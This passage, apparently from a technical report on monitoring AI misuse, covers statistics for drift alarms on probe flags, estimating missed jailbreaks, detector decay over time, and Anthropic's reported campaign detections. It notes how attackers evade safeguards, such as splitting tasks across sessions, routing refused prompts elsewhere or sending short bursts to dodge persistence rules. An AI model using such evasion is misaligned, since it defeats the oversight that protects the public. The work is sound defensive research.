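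Some attackers never try again on the same service. Anthropic describes a platform for life scientists that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Its developer later changed the software to send prompts Claude normally rejected straight to more permissive models. To Anthropic, this would look like a fall in misuse.

### A second classifier

A second classifier that reads the text can check the probe's flags. Suppose it also flags 80% of the exchanges the probe flags correctly and 10% of those the probe flags wrongly. If the probe flags 60 harmful and 440 benign exchanges on a normal day, the second classifier would flag about 92 of them. With 150 extra flags from the probe, that count would rise to about 107 if the extra exchanges were all benign and 212 if they were all harmful. Chance usually changes these counts by only about eight, so the two cases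 would be easy to distinguish.

The calculation assumes that the new benign prompts fool the second classifier no more often than the usual ones do. If they fooled it 80% of the time, it would again agree with 212. This is a risk if both classifiers learned from similar examples, because they may make the same mistakes. In a two-stage system such as Anthropic's, the final score already includes the second classifier's result, so the team should compare the two classifiers' separate scores or use a third check.

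### Labelling 100 flags before the alarm and 100 after

Human labels measure precision, the share of flags that are correct. The next table shows what reviewers should find on average under each explanation, using the numbers from the previous section.

| Day | All flags | Harmful in a sample of 100 flags | Harmful exchanges not flagged that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 500 | 12 | 40 |
| More benign prompts that resemble attacks | 650 | 9 | 40 |
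| More attacks, same methods | 650 | 32 | 140 |
| More attacks, new method | 650 | 32 | 390 |

Suppose reviewers find 12 harmful exchanges in 100 random flags from before the alarm and 32 in 100 from after it. The 95% intervals for precision are about 7% to 20% before and 24% to 42% after. The increase is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12\times0.88}{100}+\frac{0.32\times0.68}{100}}=0.057$$

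This gives a 95% interval of about 9 to 31 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Precision can also rise because benign flags have become rarer, so the team should use it to estimate the number of correct flags. Here that estimate rises from 60 a day to 208. The increase of 148 has a 95% interval of about 81 to 215, which is strong evidence that attackers sent many of the extra exchanges.

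Samples of 100 are too small for less clear cases. If half of the extra flags were harmful, precision would rise from 12% to about 21%, and the interval for the change would run from −1 to 19 points. The team would need about 260 labels from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

The reviewers should label the two samples mixed together, without knowing which flags came after the alarm, because knowing this may lead them to expect attacks. The calculation treats the flags as independent. If a few accounts produced most of them, the true uncertainty is larger than calculated, and the team would do better to sample accounts first and then a few flags from each.

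### Estimating the attacks that the detector missed

The team cannot use the flagged samples to distinguish the last two rows of the table, because both days have 210 harmful exchanges among 650 flags. To do that, it has to estimate how many attacks the detector missed. Random sampling is too inefficient for this, since a random sample of 1,000 unflagged exchanges would contain, on average, only 0.4 of the 390 missed attacks.

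Weighted sampling makes better use of the same 1,000 labels. The team reviews a larger share of the exchanges that scored close to the threshold, then gives each harmful one a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection. If $c_i$ is the chance of selecting exchange $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if reviewers find it harmful and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of missed attacks is

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}}\frac{y_i}{c_i}$$

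An exchange with a one-in-five chance of selection therefore counts as five. The next table shows an invented result for the day of the alarm.

| Scores below the threshold | Exchanges | Reviewed | Harmful | Weight | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below | 500 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Next band | 9,000 | 400 | 10 | 22.5 | 225 |
| All others | 989,850 | 500 | 0 | 1,980 | 0 |

The estimate for the top two bands is 325, with a rough 95% interval of 190 to 460. This fits the 390 misses under the new method much better than the 140 under the known methods.

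The zero in the last row is far less informative. If 0.6% of those exchanges were attacks, reviewers would still have a 5% chance of finding none in 500, so the band could contain up to about 5,900 attacks. To show that it contained fewer than 100, they would have to read about 30,000 exchanges and find no attacks. Finding one attack in the 500 would raise the estimate by 1,980.

The team could search more efficiently by reviewing a larger share of the low-scoring exchanges that closely resemble flagged ones or come from linked accounts. The estimate remains unbiased as long as every exchange has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Attacks that an investigator finds by following leads are useful evidence, but they shouldn't be included in the estimate because their chance of selection isn't known.

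Sampling is also impossible under zero data retention, which the life-science platform used to hide its content, according to Anthropic.

### How fast do jailbreak detectors become outdated?

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* that new attacks increase misses. Their dataset covers February to December 2023 and contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Its false-negative rate, the share of jailbreaks it missed, rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

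The detector is a fine-tuned language model that reads the text of a prompt, so the result may not hold for activation probes. The jailbreaks are also partly simulated. About 3,000 of them come from 76 prompts on a jailbreak-sharing website, and the researchers sampled ten a day according to users' votes. The rise therefore mostly reflects changes in which public jailbreaks were popular. The data does not include attackers who adapt to the detector, and they could make it fail faster.

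Drift monitoring would probably have missed this decline. If attackers in the running example made 100 attempts a day, a rise in the miss rate from 0.2% to 5.5% would remove only about five flags a day, and the daily count already varies by about 22 by chance.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week on its own predictions, without new human labels. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, this cut the average false-negative rate from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for each week's detector to label most of the next week's jailbreaks correctly. When the researchers tested two automated attack methods absent from the data, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had produced harmful replies. Retraining on such predictions would train the detector to classify most of these attacks as benign.

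### Does the prompt also work on other harmful requests?

For unfamiliar attacks, Piet and colleagues propose active monitoring. This method tests what a suspected jailbreak does, whatever its wording, and needs no training or human labels. It has three steps:

1. Keep only the exchanges in which a moderation tool finds the model's reply harmful.
2. Use a language model to separate the harmful request from the rest of the prompt.
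3. Replace that request with each of ten other harmful requests, covering ten kinds of harm, and run the results through a small model. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, count the prompt as a jailbreak.

Some prompts work only for their original request, and the model keeps answering that request even after a different one replaces it. All ten replies may then be harmful but contain only one kind of harm. Counting kinds of harm prevents the common error of treating such a prompt as one that works for many requests.

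Piet and colleagues report that active monitoring had a false-negative rate of 4.1% at a false-positive rate of 1%, although their introduction misprints the 4.1% as the true-positive rate. The 4.1% covers only jailbreaks that produced a harmful reply. Active monitoring missed 18.5% of all attempts, including unsuccessful ones. On the two unfamiliar methods, it caught 51% and 79% of the prompts that had produced harmful replies, much better than the retrained detector.

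A 1% false-positive rate would mean about 10,000 false detections a day in the running example, compared with the usual 500 flags. Active monitoring would therefore be more useful for checking a cluster that the team already suspects. A general-purpose jailbreak may make the model answer ten unrelated harmful requests, which a student's security exercise is unlikely to do. But a negative result does not show that the cluster is harmless. The Iranian actor's smaller tasks looked like ordinary web development, so they contained no reusable jailbreak. The test also uses a small model, which may respond differently from the one the company serves.

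### Does any known attack method explain the prompts?

If reviewers confirm that attacks have increased, the team still needs to know whether the attack method is new. Persist-3, from Qian and colleagues, tests this using a language model's hidden representations, which are its activations for each prompt. It compares recent prompts with several known attack sources, each consisting of one attack method used against one model. It is not meant to detect a switch between two known sources.

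For each source, Persist-3 measures how far a new prompt's representation lies from that source's usual range, then converts the distance to a conformal p-value by ranking it against the distances of stored prompts from that source. If nine of 199 stored prompts are at least as far away, the p-value is 10/200, or 0.05, because both counts include the new prompt. Persist-3 then takes the negative natural logarithm of the p-value, which is about 3.0 in this example, so larger values are stronger evidence that the prompt did not come from that source.

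It then averages these values over the last ten prompts, separately for each source, and takes the lowest average, which belongs to the source that fits best. Prompts from a known source should average about 1 against that source, and the alarm limit in the main tests was 2.556. If the averages are 4.1 for source A and 1.2 for source B, the result is 1.2, so the prompts still fit source B. If they are 4.1 and 3.0, the result is 3.0, which is above the limit, so neither source fits well.

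Persist-3 raises an alarm only if the lowest average stays at or above the limit for three prompts in a row. This prevents enough brief false alarms to allow a lower limit, which improves detection overall. In tests on shorter streams, detection rose from 20.7% when one prompt was enough to 46.7% when three in a row were required. Each decision depends only on the last 12 prompts.

Qian and colleagues tested 11 attack methods on four models, treating one method at a time as unknown. Each stream had 1,000 prompts and switched to the unknown method halfway through. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of these switches (95% interval 33.5% to 62.7%), compared with 64.8% (49.0% to 79.3%) for a Shiryaev–Roberts detector that accumulates evidence over the whole stream. The intervals are wide because there were only 11 attack methods. Neither detector gave a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known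 source. Unknown attack methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect.

The researchers also replayed stored attacks to see whether an alarm could help an existing detector. When every prompt after a Persist-3 alarm went to stricter review, the share of successful attacks intercepted rose from 39.7% to 47.1% with one detector and from 30.4% to 37.4% with another. These figures hold only if the review always prevents the harmful reply.

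Persist-3 is hard to use on live traffic mainly because it needs a stream of attack prompts already separated from benign ones. On a normal day in the running example, only about one in ten flagged exchanges is harmful. The other nine would match no known attack source and could cause constant alarms. Adding benign flags as another known source would not fully solve this, because all ten prompts in the window have to match a single source. The team could instead run Persist-3 on exchanges that reviewers have confirmed as attacks, but it would have to wait for labels, and the stream would leave out attacks nobody had caught.

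### How Anthropic found real campaigns

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four ways the company finds misuse: detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. The September report gives the first lead for many of its cases, including these six.

| Operation | Activity on Claude | First lead |
|---|---|---|
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | One account writing daily radio and online content | Tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner |
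| Political posts in Kenya | One account writing batches of 50 posts | Tip from OpenAI |
| Election manipulation in Malaysia | One account building a system to run about 1,000 fake social media accounts | Anthropic's internal detections |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | 29 accounts running a fixed script | Anthropic's internal investigations |
| Guided rocket software in Yemen | Work split across many sessions to hide its purpose | Anthropic's internal investigations |
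| Research to make the chikungunya virus more dangerous | A platform serving dozens of life scientists | One request blocked by a biology classifier |

Anthropic does not attribute any of these discoveries to a change in a score distribution. The phrase "internal detections" could cover many methods, and the company does not explain which ones it used.

Most of these operations would have been too small for the drift tests described so far. The person in Bangladesh produced at least 1,500 headlines in batches of 15, which requires only about 100 requests. The chikungunya investigation began with a single blocked request for help with a grant application. The request stood out for its combination of the proposed research and a link to a military institute. A team that waited for a statistical alarm before reading its most serious flags would have missed this request.

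The number of flags is also a poor guide to how dangerous an account is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found them. The accounts with the highest risk scores often used ordinary numbers and types of techniques. One espionage group used 30 techniques and received the maximum score of 100, while several low-risk accounts used more techniques. The group stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack with little human involvement.

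Guru and colleagues say Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers and probes to cover behaviour typical of high-risk accounts. Their sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so it can't show how undetected attackers behave.

Sometimes even a careful reviewer cannot recognize the harm from one exchange. Anthropic's September report describes a group of dating apps that used Claude to impersonate real people and persuade users to buy credits. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception or the payments. Most of the accounts used proxy networks based in China, and Anthropic says it often catches such accounts through general checks for account abuse.

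## How are alarm limits set without constant false alerts?

Investigating an alarm takes hours, so before setting alarm limits, a monitoring team should decide how many false alarms it has time to investigate. A false alarm here is one that occurs when neither the traffic nor the system has changed. Harmless changes, such as a product launch, also cause alarms, and strict limits may not prevent them. Most of the evidence on setting limits comes from disease surveillance, website operations and simulations, not from misuse probes.

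### How many false alarms can the staff handle?

*Being On-Call*, Google's guide to how its engineers respond to faults, says an incident takes six hours on average, including the follow-up work. Google therefore allows at most two incidents per 12-hour shift. It also warns that frequent low-priority alerts tire staff, who may then give serious alerts too little attention. A drift alarm could easily take as long as one of Google's incidents if reviewers have to label 200 flags and look into the accounts behind them.

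Suppose the team in the running example counts the exchanges above four cut-offs, in its total traffic and in each of 49 segments. That makes 200 tests a day. At the 5% level, these tests would produce ten false alarms a day when nothing has changed, or 60 hours of work. To limit false alarms to one a month, the team has to run each of the month's 6,000 tests at a level of 1 in 6,000.

| | 5% per test | 1 in 6,000 per test |
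|---|---|---|
| False alarms from 200 daily tests | 10 a day | 1 a month |
| Limit in standard deviations above normal | 1.64 | 3.59 |
| Limit for a chart that usually shows 500 flags | 537 | 580 |
| Limit for a chart that usually shows 5 flags | 10 | 16 |

These limits assume that flag counts follow a Poisson distribution. The stricter level reduces sensitivity only slightly on the large chart, where a 16% rise still causes an alarm. On the small chart, flags could triple without causing one.

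### Bonferroni, false-discovery rates or fewer charts?

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error equally among the tests. It works even if the tests are related, because the expected number of false alarms is still the sum of the individual error levels. However, related charts tend to cross their limits together, so the team might get three false alarms on one day and then none for three months. Google recommends grouping related alerts so that each incident produces about one alert.

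The team can also divide its false-alert budget unequally. If it gives half to the eight most important charts and half to the other 192, the limits are 2.9 standard deviations for the eight and 3.8 for the rest. Dropping the 192 charts and giving the eight the whole budget would lower their limit only to 2.6. That is a small gain in sensitivity, and the team could miss a campaign concentrated in one segment. A better reason to have fewer charts is that someone has to maintain each one and check that its limit still works.

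Merging small segments can hide a problem in one of them. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide to alerts about service failures, suggests merging services with little traffic, but notes that the complete failure of one small service may then go unnoticed. Duchemin, Noufaily and Hocine (2023), in *A statistical algorithm for outbreak detection in multisite settings*, keep the segments separate but fit one model to all of them. Their model, built to monitor sick leave across companies, treats each company's usual level as a draw from a common distribution, so the estimate for a company with little data also uses data from the others.

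Another approach is to rank the alarms. *Automated Biosurveillance Data from England and Wales, 1991–2011*, an analysis of a large database of infections, argues that ranking unusual counts correctly may matter more than achieving exact error rates. A team that can investigate one alarm a week could choose the highest-ranked one. This keeps the workload constant, but the team would investigate an alarm even in weeks when nothing has happened.

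Statisticians also control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. This sounds closer to what staff care about, but it is awkward when real changes are rare. Let $\alpha_t$ be the level of test $t$ and $R(T)$ the number of alarms in the first $T$ tests. A common online rule, called LORD, chooses the levels so that

$$\frac{\sum_{t\le T}\alpha_t}{\max(R(T),1)}\le\alpha$$

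With a target α of 10% and no alarms yet, the test levels can total at most 0.1, however long monitoring lasts. They must therefore shrink towards zero, until even a large campaign cannot cause an alarm. This problem is known as alpha-death. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) addresses it by gradually reducing the weight of old tests. If each new test multiplies the weight of earlier ones by δ, the level never has to fall below $\alpha\eta(1-\delta)$, where η is a smoothing constant.

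In simulations with streams of 20,000 tests, the older rules detected almost nothing once anomalies became rare. The new rules kept detecting them, although more of their alarms were false. Rebjock and colleagues also found that their rules and a simple fixed threshold offered similar trade-offs between missed anomalies and false alarms. But their method has the advantage of letting users choose a target in advance without labels.

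In the running example, δ has a large effect on the workload, so by choosing it the team is in effect still setting a budget of false alarms. With α at 10%, η at 1 and δ at 0.99, the lowest level is 0.001, which gives about six false alarms a month from 200 daily tests. The rule also gives little weight to results more than half a day old. Raising δ to extend this window to about a month, or 6,000 tests, reduces the lowest level to 1 in 60,000, or one false alarm every ten months.

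*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) explains why the two goals conflict. Any procedure with a finite average run length eventually raises an alarm, even if nothing ever changes. In that case, waiting for the first alarm and reporting it gives a false discovery rate of 100%, however long the wait.

They propose limiting the error per unit of monitoring time instead. If the limit is 1/300 per day, the false discovery rate is at most 10% for any period with an expected length of up to 30 days. One of their methods, an adaptation of Bonferroni, runs an e-detector on each chart and compares every e-detector with the same threshold. For 200 charts and one false alarm a month, that threshold is 200 × 30 = 6,000.

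Their other method lowers the threshold when several charts show evidence together. If five charts all reach a fifth of the usual threshold, the method reports all five. This could help detect a jailbreak that spreads across many products. The review *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) warns that some other methods that control the false discovery rate can be slow to detect late changes because their thresholds rise over time.

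For a service with only a few campaigns a year, a fixed budget with unequal shares is probably the most practical choice. Staff can understand it, and it does not depend on how many alarms came before.

### What counts as one chance of a false alarm?

A false-alarm budget is only useful if the team counts false alarms per week or month, the same way it counts the work they cause. A test with a 0.13% false-alarm rate gives a false alarm about once every two years if it runs daily, but about once a month if it runs hourly.

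*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* examines this problem for probes on AI agents, where a single task may give the probe many chances to flag something. The study concerns flags on individual tasks, not alarms about a score distribution, but the arithmetic is the same. If each of ten independent chances has a 5% false-positive rate, the rate for the whole task is

$$1-0.95^{10}=40.1\%$$

If a detector scores each benign task ten times, with a 5% false alert rate per score, the rate per task is 5% when the scores always rise and fall together and 50% when no two false alerts occur in the same task. The rate per score therefore does not determine the rate per task. To account for this, the study takes the highest score from each benign task and sets the threshold using those maxima.

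Even that did not guarantee the intended rate on new data. In one test, Gao used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter malicious instructions hidden in tool output. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. Gao set thresholds on 100 cases with at least one safe attempt, aiming to flag safe attempts in at most 10% of cases. On 75 new cases, the activation probe flagged 14 (18.7%), and a monitor that combined the probe with text features flagged 15 (20.0%).

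If the two sets had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more would have been 0.17%, so the tasks used to set the threshold evidently differed from the later ones. A drift monitor can have the same problem if the team sets its limits in a quiet month and applies them in a busy one.

### Why do textbook limits fail on real traffic?

The Poisson limits above assume a constant average and unrelated flags. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that neither assumption holds, although its data contain no misuse scores. The paper covers 6.12 billion requests to a commercial platform between April 2025 and April 2026. Traffic was highest in the afternoon and evening (UTC) and lower at night and at weekends. The median reply shrank from a few hundred tokens to under 100 during the year. Shorter replies would probably mean lower scores from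 a probe that stores the highest running score.

Requests also came in bursts. About half of follow-up requests from the same user to the same model came within 0.1 second, and about 80% came within ten seconds. For some models, many users became active at the same time. Nixon and colleagues suggest these users may have been related accounts or coordinated applications. Busy periods also tended to follow busy periods.

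A few large customers can send most of a service's requests. *ServeGen* (2025) reports that 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests in one workload, and attributes most changes in the overall pattern to changes in the top clients' request rates. If one of these clients sends prompts that resemble attacks, the flag count depends partly on when that client sends them.

When flags come in independent bursts, the ratio of the daily count's variance to its mean is the average size of the burst that a randomly chosen flag belongs to. Suppose 400 of the 500 daily flags come singly and 100 come in bursts of 16. Then the ratio is

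$$\frac{400\times1+100\times16}{500}=4$$

The standard deviation is therefore 45 flags, twice the Poisson value of 22. A three-sigma limit of 567 calculated from the Poisson value is only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Its one-sided false-alarm rate is about 6.7% a day instead of 0.13%, or one false alarm every 15 days instead of every two years.

Day-to-day variation in the underlying rate can have the same effect without any bursts. If the expected number of flags per day has a standard deviation of 39, or about 8% of its mean, the variance of the daily count is again four times the Poisson value.

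With this extra variance, the limit for a level of 1 in 6,000 rises from 580 to 660. A day with 650 flags, which the Poisson calculation put 6.7 standard deviations above normal, would no longer trigger an alarm. If the team gave this chart a larger share of the budget, as in the unequal division above, the limit would be 628 and 650 flags would trigger an alarm.

### Seasonal baselines and negative-binomial limits

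A seasonal baseline predicts the normal count for each day separately. Suppose a service usually has 540 flags on each weekday and 400 on each weekend day, an average of 500 a day. A single limit of 567 would then give false alarms on about 12% of weekdays, even if the counts were otherwise Poisson. On a Sunday, flags would have to rise by 42% to reach the limit.

False alerts are also a long-standing problem in disease surveillance. *Comparing malaria early detection methods in a declining transmission setting* tested methods on 7.5 years of data from Ethiopia's Amhara region. Methods with a very short historical window detected most outbreaks but could not distinguish them from seasonal rises, so they gave many false alerts. Versions of the Farrington algorithm that adjusted for the season had a much higher share of correct alerts.

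A simple baseline of this kind is a regression on past days:

$$\ln\mu_t=a+bt+s_{d(t)}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the expected count on day $t$, $b$ allows for steady growth, and $s_{d(t)}$ adjusts for the day of the week. A quasi-Poisson model sets the variance to a constant multiple of $\mu_t$ and estimates that multiple from the past counts. With a multiple of four, the three-sigma limit is 679 on weekdays and 520 at weekends.

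The systems used in England and Wales express each count $y$ as an exceedance score, where $U$ is the limit:

$$X=\frac{y-\mu}{U-\mu}$$

Staff investigate if $X$ is at least 1. A weekday count of 650 gives 0.79, while a Sunday count of 550 gives 1.25, although both are 110 to 150 flags above normal. Staff can also use $X$ to rank alarms from charts of different sizes.

*Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2016) tested three outbreak detection systems on weekly counts for 959 infections. All three accounted for seasonal patterns and extra variance. The two newer systems used more of the past data and down-weighted unusually high past counts less aggressively.

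| System | False-positive rate per week | Outbreaks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.63% | 57% |
| Newer, quasi-Poisson | 0.87% | 53% |
| Newer, negative binomial | 0.76% | 51% |

The newer systems roughly halved the false-positive rate but detected slightly fewer outbreaks. They also took longer to detect outbreaks lasting 11 weeks or more, with an average delay of over 2.4 weeks compared with 1.3 for the original system. The original system's high false-positive rate came partly from removing too much data from the baseline. A misuse team could make the same mistake by discarding every busy day from the reference data in case it contained an attack. Ordinary busy days would then cause alarms later.

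The negative-binomial distribution is most useful for small counts. Like the quasi-Poisson model, it allows for extra variance, but it also allows for the long upper tail that such counts usually have. If a segment averages five flags a day with a variance of 20, a limit three standard deviations above the mean is 18.4. Under a normal distribution, the count would exceed that limit by chance on 0.13% of days. Under a negative-binomial distribution, it would do so on 1.5% of days, and reducing that to 0.13% would require a limit of about 28.

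The team also has to choose how the variance changes with volume. In the standard negative-binomial model, the variance is $\mu+\mu^2/k$, where $k$ is a constant. If $k$ is 167, a chart with 500 flags a day has four times the Poisson variance, but a chart with 50 has only 1.3 times. A quasi-Poisson model with a multiple of four would give both charts four times the Poisson variance. The negative-binomial model fits days when the whole service is busier, and the quasi-Poisson model fits bursts from individual users. The team can use past data from charts of different sizes to check which model is closer.

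A good baseline adds no delay, but it can hide slow attacks, because a campaign that grows steadily for weeks may become part of the trend. Using only recent data also adds noise. If the baseline for a Monday is the average of the previous four Mondays, the limit has to be about 12% further from the mean to allow for the uncertainty in that average.

Some traffic may not have a useful daily pattern. *Prism* (2025) examined four records of requests to AI models and found that a model's traffic at one time of day was almost no help in predicting its traffic at the same time the next day. This may be because the paper looked at models individually, and a single model's traffic is more erratic than a large platform's total. Before adopting a seasonal baseline, the team should check that it predicts counts in later weeks better than a plain average does.

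### Setting limits from past traffic

Block resampling estimates a limit without assuming any particular distribution. The team divides quiet past traffic into blocks, such as whole days, and draws some at random to build an artificial reference window and live window. It calculates the drift statistic for this pair and repeats the process thousands of times. The limit for a 1% false-alarm rate is the value that only 1% of the pairs exceed.

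Keeping each day whole preserves the bursts and the daily cycle. Shuffling individual exchanges instead would break up the bursts and give roughly the textbook limit again. The blocks should also cover the same weekdays as the real comparison. Longer blocks, such as weeks, preserve more of the dependence between days, but there are fewer of them.

Resampling cannot show what happens on kinds of days that the data do not contain, which makes very strict limits hard to check. A formula in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* shows how many independent quiet periods are necessary. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most $a$, the number has to be at least

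$$m=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-a)}$$

Setting a limit with a daily false-alert rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence, requires 59 days of drift-free data. A rate of 1 in 6,000 requires about 18,000 days, or 49 years, so a team that uses such a limit is relying on a model of the distribution's tail.

The team could avoid this by combining the charts. It would record the highest exceedance score across all 200 charts each day and set a single limit for these daily maxima. One false alarm a month would then mean a false alarm on 1 day in 30, and 89 quiet days are enough to set a limit for that rate. The limit accounts for related charts because the past maxima came from the same charts. With only 89 days, the limit would be the highest value ever recorded, so a single odd day could make it too high.

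The last step is to replay stored scores through the whole system and count the alarms. In the running example, a year of scores takes up only about 1.5 gigabytes. To find out what the limits would miss, the team can add artificial campaigns to the replay, such as 150 extra flags a day from six accounts, at different times of the week.

Enki and colleagues made such tests realistic by separating each infection's history into a normal baseline and a series of outbreaks, moving the outbreaks forward by a year, and adding them back. Each outbreak stayed in the same season, and the researchers knew where the outbreaks were. The systems detected only about half of the outbreaks that lasted one week, but over 80% of those that lasted at least seven weeks. A misuse team could use the same method with confirmed misuse campaigns, though it would have far fewer to work with.

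### Minimum effect sizes and persistence rules

A minimum effect size, like the one described for KS, is also useful for large counts. In the running example, 100,000 exchanges usually exceed the lowest cut-off. Even with four times the Poisson variance, a rise of 2.3% would trigger an alarm set at a level of 1 in 6,000. If the team also requires a rise of at least 5%, and the count grows by one percentage point a day, the alarm comes on day five instead of day three. A rise that levels off at 4% would never trigger an alarm.

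The same rule would have no effect on the flag count, because the count has to rise by 32% before it exceeds the limit of 660. The team should therefore choose a separate minimum for each chart.

Persistence rules raise an alarm only when a statistic stays above its limit for several periods in a row. The next table compares some rules for the daily flag count, which has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 45 and is assumed to be roughly normal and independent from day to day. In the last column, day one is the first day of the campaign.

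| Alarm rule | Average days between false alarms | Average days to detect 150 extra flags a day |
|---|---|---|
| Above 567 on one day | 15 | 1.0 |
| Above 567 on two days in a row | 240 | 2.1 |
| Above 634 on one day | 740 | 1.6 |
| Above 660 on one day | 6,000 | 2.5 |

Requiring two consecutive days above 567 greatly reduces false alarms, but requiring a single day above 634 is better on both counts. The two-day rule looks even worse if busy days cluster. If a day above 567 has a 40% chance of being followed by another, instead of 6.7%, the second day would confirm a false alarm six times as often.

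Google advises against using persistence rules, which alert only after a problem has lasted a set time, for service failures. A rule that waits an hour takes as long to report a total failure as a minor one. It may also miss repeated short failures, because every return to normal resets the timer. In one of Google's examples, a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten, but an alert that requires ten minutes of continuous errors never goes off. An attacker who sends requests in short bursts could avoid a persistence rule in the same way.

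Google recommends combining a long window with one about a twelfth as long. The alert fires only when the error rate is high in both, for example over the last hour and the last five minutes. The long window provides enough data, and the short one shows that the problem is still happening. For a misuse probe, the windows could be 24 hours and two hours. Requiring both adds little delay if a misuse campaign is continuous. For campaigns that stop and start, the team should still record when the long window alone exceeds its limit.

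Requiring several readings in a row above the limit can be worthwhile when it allows a lower limit, as Persist-3's three-prompt rule did for new jailbreak methods. CUSUM usually makes better use of several days' data, because it adds up how far each day is above normal instead of only checking whether each day crossed the limit.

### Five detectors on unchanged data

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often common drift detectors give false alarms when run daily. The data came from Adult Income, a public dataset about people's jobs and earnings with about 30,000 usable records and 14 features. Each simulated day was a random batch of 50 to 500 records. The first experiment ran for 30 simulated days with no drift, and Singh counted the days with an alarm, averaged over five runs.

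Besides KS and PSI, he tested two methods that compare all features at once, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD). The fifth method, adversarial validation, trains a classifier to distinguish new records from old ones and raises an alarm if its AUROC reaches 0.6. PSI used a cut-off of 0.2, and KS, MMD and LSDD used the 5% significance level.

In the second experiment, Singh gradually raised people's ages in the data over ten days and measured the share of those days with an alarm. The last two columns show the results for the smallest and largest shifts.

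| Detector | False-alarm days, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 | Batches of 500 | Detection, 5-year shift | Detection, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 46% |

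KS had the best balance of few false alarms and good detection. For a 20-year shift, it gave its first alarm after two days on average, compared with 2.6 for PSI and 3.6 for LSDD. MMD rarely gave false alarms, but it never detected the drift. PSI was useless in small batches, as its sampling error would suggest. If any of 14 independent features could cause an alarm, the chi-square formula predicts about seven alarm days for batches of 100, but PSI had 29. Empty bins may explain the difference, since some features have many rare values.

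The figures for KS are surprisingly low. A single test at the 5% level should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and separate tests on 14 independent features would give an alarm on about 15 of those days. Singh's software may have corrected for the number of features, because alibi-detect, one of the libraries he used, does so by default for KS.

The paper also reports that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but its detailed tables show identical results with and without the correction at every batch size. It gives the corrected significance level as 0.007, although 0.05 divided by 14 is 0.0036. The study therefore provides no usable evidence about how Bonferroni correction affects these detectors.

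KS might not do as well on a large service. If the scores are independent and nothing has changed, its false-alarm rate is the same for 500 scores as for a million. But KS detects smaller changes in larger samples. In Singh's largest batches, of 500 scores, it took a gap of about six percentage points to trigger an alarm, while for two windows of a million scores it takes only 0.19 points. If harmless changes in customers' work move 1% of traffic across some score from one day to the next, KS would miss this in a batch of 500 but give an alarm almost every day on the full traffic.

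Related exchanges would also cause false alarms, and larger windows wouldn't prevent them. If the sampling variance of the score distribution were four times what it would be with independent exchanges, a daily KS test at the 5% level would give a false alarm on about 75% of days. A team with large windows needs both a minimum effect size and a limit based on block resampling to expect results like Singh's.

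### Why most alarms can be false

Even with good limits, most alarms may be false because campaigns are rare. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits a detection system's performance.

Suppose large campaigns begin on four days a year, the monitoring system detects 80% of them, and false alarms occur on one day in 30. Let $p$ be the chance that a campaign begins on a given day, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the daily false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm comes from a campaign is

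$$\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}=\frac{0.011\times0.8}{0.011\times0.8+0.989\times0.033}=21\%$$

About four out of five alarms are then false, even though the system detects most campaigns and gives only one false alarm a month. The next table shows other budgets with the same detection rate, assuming each alarm takes six hours to investigate.

| False alarms | Share of alarms from campaigns | Staff hours per campaign found |
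|---|---|---|
| 10 a day | 0.09% | 6,850 |
| 1 a week | 6% | 104 |
| 1 a month | 21% | 29 |
| 1 every three months | 44% | 14 |

The table makes strict limits look somewhat better than they are, because in practice they would also lower the detection rate. A low share of true alarms is not necessarily a reason to tighten the limits. Taking 29 hours to find a campaign that seeks help with a biological weapon would be worthwhile, though it might not be for a spam campaign. The main concern is whether staff still investigate each alarm properly when they expect four out of five to be false.

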